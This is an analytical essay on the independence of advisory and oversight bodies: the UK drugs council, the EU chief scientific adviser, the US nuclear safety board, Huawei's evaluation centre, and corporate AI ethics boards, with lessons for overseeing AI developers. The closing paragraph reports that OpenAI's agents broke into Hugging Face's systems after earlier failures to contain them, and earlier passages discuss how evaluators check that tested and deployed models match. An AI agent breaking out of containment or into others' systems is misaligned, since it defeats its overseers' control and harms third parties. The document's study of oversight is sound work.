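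Advisers gained substantial protections on paper. Under the Government Office for Science text, they are free from political interference, may publish their research, and may talk to the media without the government's permission. They may make their advice public even when it contradicts policy, subject to normal confidentiality. Departments should publish advice unless there is an overriding reason not to, such as national security, and should publicly acknowledge any non-disclosure agreement an adviser has to sign. The rule on non-disclosure agreements would be useful for AI safety evidence, because outsiders would at least know that an adviser was restricted.

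In return, advisers must respect the government's democratic mandate, accept that science is only part of what ministers consider, and make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Neither they nor the government should "act to undermine mutual trust". Harris had attacked this clause in the draft. He argued that a minister embarrassed by a headline could announce that trust had gone and sack the adviser for breaking the rules, according to the Media Awareness Project's copy of *Science Advisers Given Right To Dissent*. Nutt said he felt vindicated because the Principles, as he read them, would now allow the remarks he had lost his post over. Both readings are possible, and the Principles do not specify which clause takes precedence when public dissent has damaged trust.

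Under the Principles, ministers make the final decision, but they should publicly explain any departure from scientific advice and should normally meet a committee's chair before rejecting its advice. This is close to a duty to respond, but it has no legal force. Ministers also keep the power to appoint and dismiss advisers, which the Principles do not mention. A Commons committee asked for the rules to go into the Ministerial Code, according to the UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009), and under the May 2010 code ministers were to have regard to them. The Principles do not cover chief scientific advisers or other civil servants.

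The first test came within days, on 29 March 2010, when the council recommended a ban on mephedrone, a stimulant that was then legal and the subject of alarming press stories. Johnson announced the same day that he would ban it. Under the Principles, the timing of a response should show proper consideration. Eric Carlin, a council member, resigned that week, complaining that media and political pressure had driven the decision. Few others objected, because Johnson had agreed with the advice.

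In 2013 a later home secretary rejected the council's advice not to ban khat, a leaf that people chew as a mild stimulant, under the 1971 Act. Another rejected the same advice on nitrous oxide in 2023. Ministers banned both drugs, but the advice was public and they gave reasons, so anyone could judge the disagreement. The Principles worked reasonably well in these cases, even though ministers did not follow the advice.

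The Principles worked less well on appointments. In 2019 Alex Stevens, a criminologist, resigned from the council over the Home Office's political vetting of candidates, which had kept out people who had criticised the government. A minister who screens out critics has less need to dismiss them later. The hardest case would be a chair who campaigns against a minister's decision and relies on the Principles for protection, and this has not arisen as prominently since Nutt. The government's page for the document, *Scientific advice to government* (2010), lists no revision since publication.

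### Anne Glover and the European Commission

In January 2012, José Manuel Barroso appointed Glover as the first chief scientific adviser to the president of the European Commission. She had held the same role in Scotland. She had a small staff and no authority over the Commission's departments or the EU's scientific agencies, so her influence depended on Barroso's willingness to listen.

Her advice to him was confidential, but she spoke freely in public. In 2012 she told the news site EurActiv that there was no substantiated case of genetically modified (GM) crops harming health or the environment, and that GM food was no riskier to eat than conventional food. Several European governments opposed the crops and many voters disliked them. In 2014 she complained that the Commission found it difficult to separate gathering evidence from its political aims.

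That July, Greenpeace, Corporate Europe Observatory and other campaign groups wrote to Jean-Claude Juncker, who was about to succeed Barroso, and asked him not to appoint another chief scientific adviser. They argued that the post concentrated too much influence in one person and undermined the more thorough assessments the Commission's departments carried out or commissioned. They accused Glover of presenting a one-sided view of GM crops and objected that outsiders could not examine her advice to the president. They said Juncker should take advice from a range of independent sources in several disciplines.

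Scientific organisations and many individual researchers wrote to defend the post. They feared that politicians would learn to get rid of advisers whose evidence offended a well-organised lobby. They also thought that a president needed a scientist close at hand to point out when a proposal had no evidence behind it. Glover's position on the safety of GM food was consistent with a review of EU-funded research that the Commission had published in 2010, which concluded that the technology was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding.

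The campaigners were wrong, I think it is fair to say, to treat her summary of the safety evidence as a disqualification.

Their complaint about secrecy was much stronger. Whether Europe should grow GM crops is a broader question than whether GM food is safe to eat, because it also involves weedkillers, seed prices and what consumers want. Publishing Glover's private advice would have shown whether she kept those questions apart. Because the advice was secret, her defenders could vouch only for her public remarks.

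In November 2014 Glover told colleagues that her post no longer existed. The Commission said it had ended with Barroso's term, and that Juncker valued independent advice but had not yet decided how to get it. This was the outcome the campaigners had asked for, but their letter may not have caused it. Juncker was reorganising the president's advisers anyway, and might have let his predecessor's personal appointment expire without any lobbying.

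### The committee that replaced her

In 2015 the Commission set up the Scientific Advice Mechanism. Its main body is a group of seven senior scientists from different fields and countries, now called the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. For a major question, a consortium of Europe's academies first gathers specialists to review the evidence. The advisers use the review to write an opinion with recommendations for the Commission. The Commission publishes both documents, so readers can check whether the recommendations follow from the evidence.

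The new arrangement answered the campaigners' complaints about secrecy and about relying on one person, but they liked its advice no better. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that crops made by gene editing, which alters a plant's existing DNA, fell under the strict GM rules. That November the advisers published a statement calling for those rules to be revised. The group survived, and in 2023 the Commission proposed looser rules for some gene-edited plants. This is weak evidence of the group's independence, because the advice suited a Commission that was itself moving towards reform. Advice that the Commission did not welcome would have been a better test.

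The mechanism is also slower. A full evidence review and opinion can take a year or more, whereas a single adviser can answer a president's question the same afternoon. Outsiders can check the mechanism's advice, but the Commission lost a scientist whose main job was to advise the president personally.

### Dismissal and abolition

Johnson dismissed Nutt but kept the council, while Juncker let Glover's post lapse. Dismissal is more conspicuous. Johnson had to defend his decision in Parliament, lost several more council members, and caused a controversy that led to new rules. Juncker did not have to accuse Glover of anything. When a post lapses with the politician who created it, the successor can say, perhaps truthfully, that the decision had nothing to do with the advice.

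Rules like the 2010 Principles do little to protect an adviser's post from being abolished, because they govern how ministers treat advisers who are in post. A statute offers more protection. Johnson could replace Nutt quickly, but he still had to consult the council before changing the drug laws, and only Parliament could have removed that obligation. Even a fixed term running past the end of Barroso's presidency would have forced Juncker to remove Glover openly or work with her for a while.

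A single adviser has no colleagues who can resign in protest or carry on the work. Critics can also dismiss the advice as one person's opinion, as the campaigners did with Glover, and that charge is hard to answer when the advice is secret. Nutt could point to a published report by a council that included police officers, doctors and a judge as well as pharmacologists. He still lost his job, but the council's advice on cannabis remained public, and within months the council was advising the Home Office on new drugs under his successor, Les Iversen.

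## Public reports on secret safety evidence: nuclear weapons plants and Huawei equipment

Much of the evidence behind safety advice on nuclear weapons plants and telephone network software is classified or belongs to a company, so readers usually can't look it up the way they could look up the studies the drugs council cited on cannabis. Two bodies have published such advice anyway. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the US energy secretary. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a laboratory in Oxfordshire, examined the Chinese manufacturer's equipment for the British government, and a separate oversight board published the verdicts.

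### What the Safety Board can do

During the Cold War, the US government shielded its nuclear weapons plants from independent oversight to maximise production, and the plants seriously harmed workers, neighbours and the surrounding land, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Congress created the Safety Board in 1988 after revelations of reckless operations. The Energy Department owns the plants, hires the contractors that run them and regulates their safety, so it had been judging its own work.

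The president nominates five nuclear-safety experts to the Safety Board, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may have a significant financial relationship with the department or its contractors. The *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (DNFSB, 2023) lets them hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and station inspectors at the plants. In fiscal year 2025, 14 resident inspectors wrote 249 weekly reports, all public (DNFSB, 2026).

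The Safety Board's members can make recommendations and order the energy secretary to report to them on a safety question, but they cannot set safety rules, fine anyone or hold up the construction of a plant. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) cites the board's view that an order to report gets a quicker answer, while recommendations work best on problems that many plants share.

### A recommendation from accident to answer

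In February 2014 a truck caught fire underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico for waste from weapons production. Nine days later a waste drum burst and released radioactive material, some of which reached the surface. That September the Safety Board recommended that the department strengthen its emergency preparations, partly because of how it had responded to these accidents (Jacobson and Fletcher, 2014, *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer*).

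The secretary knew the recommendation was coming. By law, the Safety Board must send the secretary a draft, with its data and analysis, at least 30 days before the final text, so that the secretary can comment on it. Once the secretary has the final text, the Safety Board must promptly publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, along with any related correspondence from the secretary. The public then has 30 days to comment.

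The secretary has 45 days from publication to say in writing whether the department accepts the recommendation, in whole or in part, and what it will do. The Safety Board can extend the deadline by up to 45 days. The secretary must publish the response when sending it. In this case, the department accepted the recommendation in early November.

After accepting a recommendation, the department has to produce a plan within 90 days and is supposed to carry it out within a year. In November it told the Safety Board that the emergency improvements would take longer. The law allows this if the secretary explains the delay to Congress and says when the work will be finished.

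If the secretary of energy rejects a recommendation, the Safety Board must either reaffirm it or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, which goes into the Federal Register and to six congressional committees with the reasons. In April 2011, for example, the Safety Board reaffirmed a recommendation on how the department defines adequate protection, and the Department of Energy's *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010–1* (2011) appeared in June.

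The process can be much slower. In April 2020 the Safety Board gave the department another 45 days to answer a recommendation against changing the nuclear safety rules, according to *DNFSB Gives Energy Dept. More Time to Reply to Recommendation* (Leone, 2020). The secretary's final decision, which the department sent to Congress, is dated October 2021 (Department of Energy, 2021). The law sets no deadline for the Safety Board to reaffirm a recommendation, so the department may not have caused all of the delay. A recommendation about an imminent or severe threat takes a shorter route. It goes to the president, who decides and must promptly give Congress the reasons.

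The rule does force a clear answer. In September 2019 the Safety Board insisted that the department formally accept or reject its recommendation on Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations*, 2019). That month the department rejected another recommendation, on protecting workers at the Savannah River Site from fires and explosions (Leone, *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*, 2019). The rejection did not make the workers safer, but they and Congress knew that the secretary had refused and could ask why. British chief scientific advisers have no equivalent rule.

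DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations* reports 49 recommendations from 1990 to 2007, of which 36 were closed and 13 still open. GAO counted at least seven since 1990 on worker safety, all of which the department accepted. A high acceptance rate would not prove much, because the Safety Board tries to settle problems informally first and may soften a recommendation after the secretary comments on a draft. Still, the Library of Congress' *DNFSB*, a history of the first 20 years, describes the authority the members exerted as "effectively action-forcing", even though the board can only advise.

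The Safety Board may read classified information but not publish it, so a recommendation can rest on facts that the public never sees. The law doesn't require a statement on whether the missing facts matter. METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, has written such a statement about a developer's redacted evidence.

### Order 140.1

For two decades the department's staff dealt with the Safety Board according to a manual that the two bodies had first written together in 1996. In April 2017 the heads of the department's laboratories complained that the department had let the Safety Board become the de facto regulator of all its operations. The department then drafted a replacement for the manual without the Safety Board's help. It showed the Safety Board's chairman a draft on 26 April 2018, received his informal suggestions on 7 May and issued Order 140.1 a week later.

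The department had some reason to revise the manual, which said that the Safety Board could accept or reject the department's plans. The statute gives it no such power. But the order went much further than correcting mistakes:

- The statute gave the Safety Board access to whatever "the Board considers necessary". The order left those words out, so that the department would decide what was necessary.
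- Officials could withhold drafts and keep the Safety Board out of meetings where staff were still working towards a decision.
- The order did not apply to plants in the lower hazard categories, where an accident would mainly endanger people on the site.
- It defined the public as people beyond the site boundary, which excluded the workers.

GAO found that the first three conflicted with the statute and that the fourth broke with long practice. The department had a draft legal opinion that "public" did not include workers, but it had accepted those seven recommendations on worker safety without objecting that they were outside the Safety Board's jurisdiction.

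The new policy soon affected Pantex, where the Safety Board's staff had since at least 1993 observed meetings of experts on the safety of work on nuclear explosives. In May 2018 an official told the staff they could no longer attend some of these meetings because the discussions were deliberative. The staff could still learn what the experts had concluded, but they would not hear the doubts that someone raised and the group set aside. Angela McLean asked British science councils for each member's unfiltered concerns because she worried about losing the same kind of information.

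The Safety Board's chairman wrote to the secretary in September 2018 that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish the Board's ability to perform its statutory mandate". The secretary replied in December that the order did not hinder the Safety Board's work. An official quoted by ExchangeMonitor denied that the department had tried to use the order to keep the Safety Board out of its facilities. The Safety Board held public hearings on the order, and the chairman told a House subcommittee in April 2019 that the members unanimously thought the order unlawful.

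Congress sided with the Safety Board in December 2019. It changed the law to require "prompt and unfettered access" instead of "ready access", whatever a plant's hazard category, and added the protection of workers to the Safety Board's mission. The secretary may now refuse information only to someone who lacks the right clearance or does not need it for their duties. Both sides must report refusals of written requests to Congress every six months. In return, the Safety Board may not publish protected information, including the contents of internal deliberations. That seems a fair exchange, since the staff can read a draft while the plan can still change, and early ideas are kept out of the newspapers.

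The department replaced the order in June 2020. GAO warned that the department might still stretch the exception for people who do not "need" information, and recommended a written agreement, which the department and the board signed in February 2022. The settlement worked for a while. The department refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor, and DNFSB (2025) had no refusals to report for the first half of 2025.

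### A safety board with one member

The Safety Board has had only one member, Patricia Lee, since October 2025, according to Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group in California. In January 2026 she told Congress that the department had not formally refused anything but was slow to answer, according to DNFSB (2026). On 10 March the department's leaders issued "clarifying instructions" on dealing with the Safety Board. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) says that by April officials in Nevada were refusing it information under those instructions.

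Lee complained to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, on 29 April, and in July she told Congress, in a letter from DNFSB (2026), of eight explicit refusals. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that the dispute had prevented a review of electrical testers at Pantex and that the department was withholding draft safety directives. According to Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, the Safety Board also could not get unredacted reports from top officials, operational databases or schedules of highly hazardous activities. Without the schedules, inspectors may not know when to be on site for the most dangerous work.

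These refusals came under a stronger law than the one in force in 2018. Safety Board staff have called them worse than the earlier ones, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, another campaign group. The Safety Board can report a refusal to Congress, but it depends on Congress to act.

The empty seats may be the more serious problem. nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) argues that the Safety Board cannot make formal recommendations without a quorum of three members. The statute lets a chair act without a quorum for up to a year, but only if another member agrees, and Lee is the only member. The law still requires the secretary to respond to recommendations, but nobody can make one.

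Congress also tried to prevent vacancies on the Safety Board. Within 180 days of a term ending, the president must nominate a successor or explain to a Senate committee why not. The Arms Control Association says the White House has failed to nominate the members needed. A president who dislikes the board can simply leave its seats empty, whereas politicians had to dismiss David Nutt and let Anne Glover's post lapse. Nuclear-news also blames recent Democratic administrations for vacancies.

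The same article exaggerates when it says that the public is "no longer informed" about possible dangers at the plants. The Safety Board still had about 120 staff in January 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says* (2026), and it kept publishing site reports. The public knows about the eight refusals because Congress required a report on them. An AI developer whose agreement with an evaluator is private may never have to disclose that it refused the evaluator a document.

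### The laboratory that Huawei paid for

Huawei began supplying equipment for Britain's main telephone network in the mid-2000s. Officials feared that the Chinese state might use the equipment to spy on or disrupt the network. The government agreed with Huawei to set up a laboratory rather than ban the company. The laboratory opened in 2010 and examined Huawei's products for weaknesses. Huawei paid for it and owned it through a subsidiary (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report*, 2021). The laboratory's engineers had British security clearance and could read Huawei's source code. They couldn't publish the code, which was a trade secret, or the details of unrepaired flaws, which would have helped attackers.

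In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by setting up an oversight board. Its chair was the head of what became the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. The other members came from the government and the telephone companies. Each year the board gave senior security officials its judgment of how well the arrangement was containing the risk, and it published its reports.

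The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the laboratory each year to check that it could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* describes one audit, which found no major concern. Such an audit can show whether the company interferes with the work, but not whether the engineers are good enough to find the important flaws. The NCSC reviewed the engineers' technical competence separately and thought it had improved in 2019.

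The best evidence of the laboratory's independence is that its findings badly damaged its owner, Huawei. Huawei could not easily have moved its funding elsewhere, because British telephone companies would have had trouble using its equipment without the government's confidence. An AI developer that pays an evaluator can often choose a different one next time, so payment alone may put more pressure on the evaluator than it put on the laboratory's engineers.

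### What "limited assurance" meant

For the first few years the HCSEC Oversight Board's conclusions were reassuring. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) said the laboratory had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the board could give "only limited assurance" of this, according to its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*.

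The 2018 verdict rested on engineering problems, not on evidence of spying. The engineers could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. A manufacturer converts source code into a form that machines can run. If the laboratory repeats the conversion and gets an identical result, it knows that it has inspected the right program. Huawei's conversion process was too complicated for the engineers to reproduce its output reliably. Huawei also had poor control over software from other companies, including a widely used component whose supplier was due to stop supporting it in 2020, after which nobody would routinely fix newly discovered flaws in it.

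The oversight board thought that the laboratory had done its job properly in 2018 and that its inspections had revealed these problems. The verdict may therefore have worsened since 2016 because the engineers had learned more about the equipment, rather than because the equipment had become worse.

The 2019 report was harsher. It identified "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence" (quoted in Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019). In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the engineers found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Anyone repairing a flaw in one copy would have had to check the other 69. The report's other main point was that the risks came from poor design rather than state interference, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Risks Come from Poor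 Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019).

The wording of the verdict also changed. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board gave limited assurance that the risks "have been sufficiently mitigated". Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report*, published in March 2019, gave limited assurance that they "can be sufficiently mitigated long-term". Huawei had promised to overhaul its engineering, but the board had no confidence yet that it could, and wanted sustained evidence, checked by the laboratory and the NCSC.

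This advice is useful to people who cannot see the code because the experts name the type of fault, say what they do not believe caused it, and explain what would change their minds. The phrase "limited assurance" is vaguer. A minister who reads it learns that there is reason to worry, but not how likely a serious failure is or whether to remove the equipment.

The phrase also allowed people to interpret the report as they wished. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the equipment, according to Huawei (2019). The report did not confirm that. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, which is a narrower claim. The engineers could not rule out a backdoor because they could not match the code they read to the code in use. Skadden thought that the report strengthened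 American officials' warnings about Chinese state influence, though bad engineering is a different problem from state influence.

### Why Britain removed Huawei's equipment

The government knew about both verdicts when it decided in January 2020 to let Huawei stay in Britain's 5G networks. It barred the company from the most sensitive "core" and limited it to 35% of the rest, as Tech Monitor reported. The United States had restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, and by December the laboratory was examining the changes the company had made to its products as a result. NCSC thought it could oversee those changes and that the risk from equipment outside the core was still manageable.

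On 15 May 2020 the United States further restricted Huawei's use of American technology and software to have chips made abroad. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips. According to Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G*, the NCSC said Britain could "no longer be confident it will be able to guarantee the security" of future equipment affected by the rule, because of the uncertainty about the supply chain.

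The National Security Council, chaired by Boris Johnson, reversed the January decision on 14 July. Telephone companies could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributed the change to the NCSC's new advice on the sanctions.

That explanation fits the dates. The oversight board's findings had been public for more than a year without leading to removal, and the decision to remove the equipment came two months after the sanctions. The laboratory's evidence had not become far worse between January and July. The sixth annual report, published in October, three months after the decision, again gave limited assurance, and Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reported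 that the risks still seemed manageable.

The sanctions were probably not the only reason. The Trump administration had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei (Moyo, 2020, *Huawei to be completely removed from UK’s 5G networks*), and in March 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over the company's role. The NCSC's statement about future equipment also does not explain why companies had to remove what they had already installed. Ministers may have thought that running old equipment without dependable replacements was too risky, but the rebels and the Americans also wanted it removed.

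The findings probably had a less direct effect. They justified strict limits in January and made the redesign more alarming in May. A manufacturer with tidy, well-documented software might have persuaded the NCSC that it could change its chips safely, but the laboratory had spent years showing that Huawei's software was neither tidy nor well documented. If the United States had not changed its rule, Huawei would most likely have stayed in the 5G network under the January limits, despite the oversight board's findings.

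### Plants, code and AI models

Like an AI developer, the Energy Department runs a dangerous operation, holds the evidence about its safety, and decides whether it is safe enough while under pressure to produce. A body like the Safety Board would give outsiders a legal right to the developer's test results and require the chief executive to answer recommendations in public. But developers are private companies, so those powers would have to come from a law or a contract that the developer could not easily end.

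The Safety Board's timetable would also be too slow for AI. Even if the secretary accepts a recommendation, the normal limits add up to about 17 months: 30 days for the draft, 45 for the answer, 90 for the plan and a year for the work. A plutonium building will have much the same walls and ventilation at the end of that period, and what an inspector learned about it years ago may still be useful. An AI developer could release several models in that time, so a recommendation about one of them might be obsolete before anyone acted on it. The Board's route for imminent threats would suit AI better, because it goes straight to the person who can decide.

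Nuclear engineers also understand fairly well how fires, leaks and accidental chain reactions begin. They argue about whether a ventilation system would work in a fire, but they agree on what it's for and can usually test it. Nobody has an equally reliable account of how an AI model might come to undermine human control, so a scientific adviser on AI would have to be much more open about uncertainty than a nuclear inspector.

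Huawei's code is closer to AI than a nuclear weapons plant is, but it is still easier to examine than an AI model. An engineer who finds an outdated encryption library in the code knows that it is a fault and how to fix it. Nobody can read a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, in this way, so evaluators rely heavily on testing what the model does. Tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, but they can miss a danger that appears only in circumstances nobody tried.

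The problem of matching the inspected product to the one in use does apply to AI. An evaluator needs to know that the model it tested is the one that customers, or the developer's own staff, are using. A digital fingerprint of the weights could partly confirm this, perhaps more easily than the engineers in Oxfordshire could reproduce Huawei's software. But a developer can change the instructions and filters around a model without changing the weights, so the evaluator would have to check those too, and keep doing so after release.

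The oversight board's attention to how Huawei worked may be the most useful precedent. The board could conclude, without finding every flaw, that a company with 70 copies of an encryption library could not maintain its products properly. Outside experts could similarly judge an AI developer by whether it keeps complete records of its tests, fixes reported faults and follows its own safety procedures. Failure to do these things would be a good reason to distrust its assurances. A good record would be less reassuring than it would have been for Huawei, because a developer can follow every procedure carefully and still not understand what its model will do.

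## Advisory boards appointed by technology companies

When a technology company sets up an advisory board, it usually writes the remit, chooses the members, pays the costs and can close the board at any time. Normally only the company's own promise commits it to consulting the board, whereas British ministers were required by law to consult the drugs council, even after dismissing its chair. In 2022 most members of one company's board resigned, saying the company had broken that promise.

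### Axon's ethics board and facial recognition

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the largest American maker of body-worn cameras for police. In 2018 it set up a board to advise on AI in policing and promised to publish one or two reports a year about the board's work, according to Biometric Update. In 2019 the board's 11 members included specialists in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and law enforcement.

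The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the meetings of Axon's AI ethics board, did research and drafted the public reports, according to the project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board*. Because Axon did not write the reports itself, it had less opportunity to soften the board's conclusions, though it could still ignore them.

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (June 2019) set out a four-step process for assessing new products and gave preliminary advice on facial recognition. The board distinguished three uses of the technology, according to Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras*. Face detection finds a face in an image, and re-identification finds each reappearance of the same face in a video. Face matching compares a face with a database of photographs to identify the person,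 so a mistake can lead an officer to stop the wrong person.

Axon's advisory board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and was particularly concerned that it performed unequally across races and genders. The board asked Axon not to develop face matching, and Axon agreed on the day the report came out. For any future use, the board would not endorse a system that customers could completely customise, and it wanted an open, democratic process in each place before the police adopted one, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*.

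This was a success for the board, though it is hard to say how much Axon gave up, because a company might have hesitated anyway to sell a product that misidentified people. The Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board* records that the promise applied only "given the current state of the technology". The board intended to return to the question if the technology improved. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list. The technology may have become accurate enough by then, but most of the members who would have judged that had left the board three years earlier.

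### The armed drones

In spring 2022, Axon consulted its advisory board about a small pilot of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would have used the drone only where it might prevent a shooting. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot, according to AI News.

A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced a much larger project than the one the board had rejected. Axon would develop Taser drones, station them in schools and other likely targets, and surround those places with cameras that streamed live video. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed to stop him.

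Board members had pleaded with Axon before the announcement to hold back, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Smith replied that the drone might save lives and that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety. It is better to debate a new weapon openly than to develop it in secret, but Axon could have started that debate by publishing the proposal with the board's objections.

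Smith paused the project three days after announcing it. On 6 June nine of the 12 members resigned, writing in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined believing they could influence the company. They accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine must have supported it, which suggests they objected to how Axon had treated the board as well as to the drone.

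The pause and the resignations came so close together that it is unclear how far one caused the other, and the plan had also drawn wide public criticism. Smith said Axon needed to find out whether the technology was viable and whether it could address the public's concerns. He called the resignations unfortunate because the company had not yet heard the members' questions directly, according to The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers*. That is a weak defence for ignoring the vote on the pilot, in which the board had given a clear answer. It is a better defence for the larger plan, but only because Axon had given the members hardly any time to examine it.

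The public learned the result of the vote from the people who resigned. The board's earlier reports appeared while it was advising Axon, but its advice on the drone came out only after the company had overruled it.

### Google's nine-day council

Google announced an advisory council on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April, before it had given any advice. Its eight members were to advise on questions such as facial recognition and bias in algorithms. Within a week one of them, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew, saying it was not the "right forum", as Mobile World Live reported. Segal (2019) counted 2,476 Google employees who signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reported that a drone company executive on the council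 also revived worries about military uses of AI. In a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), Google explained that the council could not function as the company had wanted. A council of like-minded experts would have avoided this fight, but conservatives could then have called it one-sided. Google alone chose the members, so its critics treated each appointment as a statement of the company's values. If outside scientific and civil society bodies had nominated the members, Google could at least have pointed to a process that it did not control.

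### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, amid growing criticism of ChatGPT's effects on young people. Its eight members specialised in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reported that critics had noticed that none specialised in suicide prevention, although a court case had linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide.

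The council's job is to advise OpenAI, ask it questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. Some members had already helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to word warnings to parents. The announcement, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), promises regular meetings but gives the council no veto and no right to publish its advice. It states that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," but does not commit the company to explaining decisions that go against the advice. OpenAI's list of members has since shrunk to six and no longer includes anyone from Stanford or Oxford. The company's page does not explain the change.

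The council's first known disagreement with OpenAI began within hours of the council's introduction, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The announcement surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman argued that OpenAI should treat adults like adults and was not "the elected moral police of the world".

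In January 2026 OpenAI told the council that it was going ahead with allowing sexually explicit conversations. The members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would gain access to the explicit conversations. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. These details came from unnamed people familiar with the meeting, not from any minutes or report by the council.

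OpenAI had evidence that supported the second fear. Its age-prediction system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given millions of them access to sexual conversations. A spokeswoman said the system performed about as well as others in the industry but would never be foolproof.

In early March OpenAI postponed the feature, saying it wanted to focus on other products. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that by 26 March the company had put the plan on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September there was still no launch date.

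OpenAI eventually did what its advisers wanted, but their advice may not have been the main reason. The reports attribute the decision to staff and investors. Investors thought the feature offered little profit for the risk, and Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* notes that OpenAI was already dropping consumer projects to concentrate on business customers. The council may have supplied arguments that staff then used, since both groups worried about dependence and children. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did without a published opinion from the council or a reply from the company.

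### A committee that can hold back a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more power than the council. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required this arrangement when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. When directors make safety decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not stockholders' financial interests.

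The committee is therefore closer to an internal regulator than to a standing science adviser. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not on the board of the business but may observe its meetings. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that nobody outside the company knows when or why the committee acted. The lack of resistance might mean that the company respects the committee's authority, or that the delays mattered little to it.

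The committee's part in the main safety decisions of 2026 is even less clear. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents. If nobody had, its power to stop a release was of little use, because the danger arose during testing.

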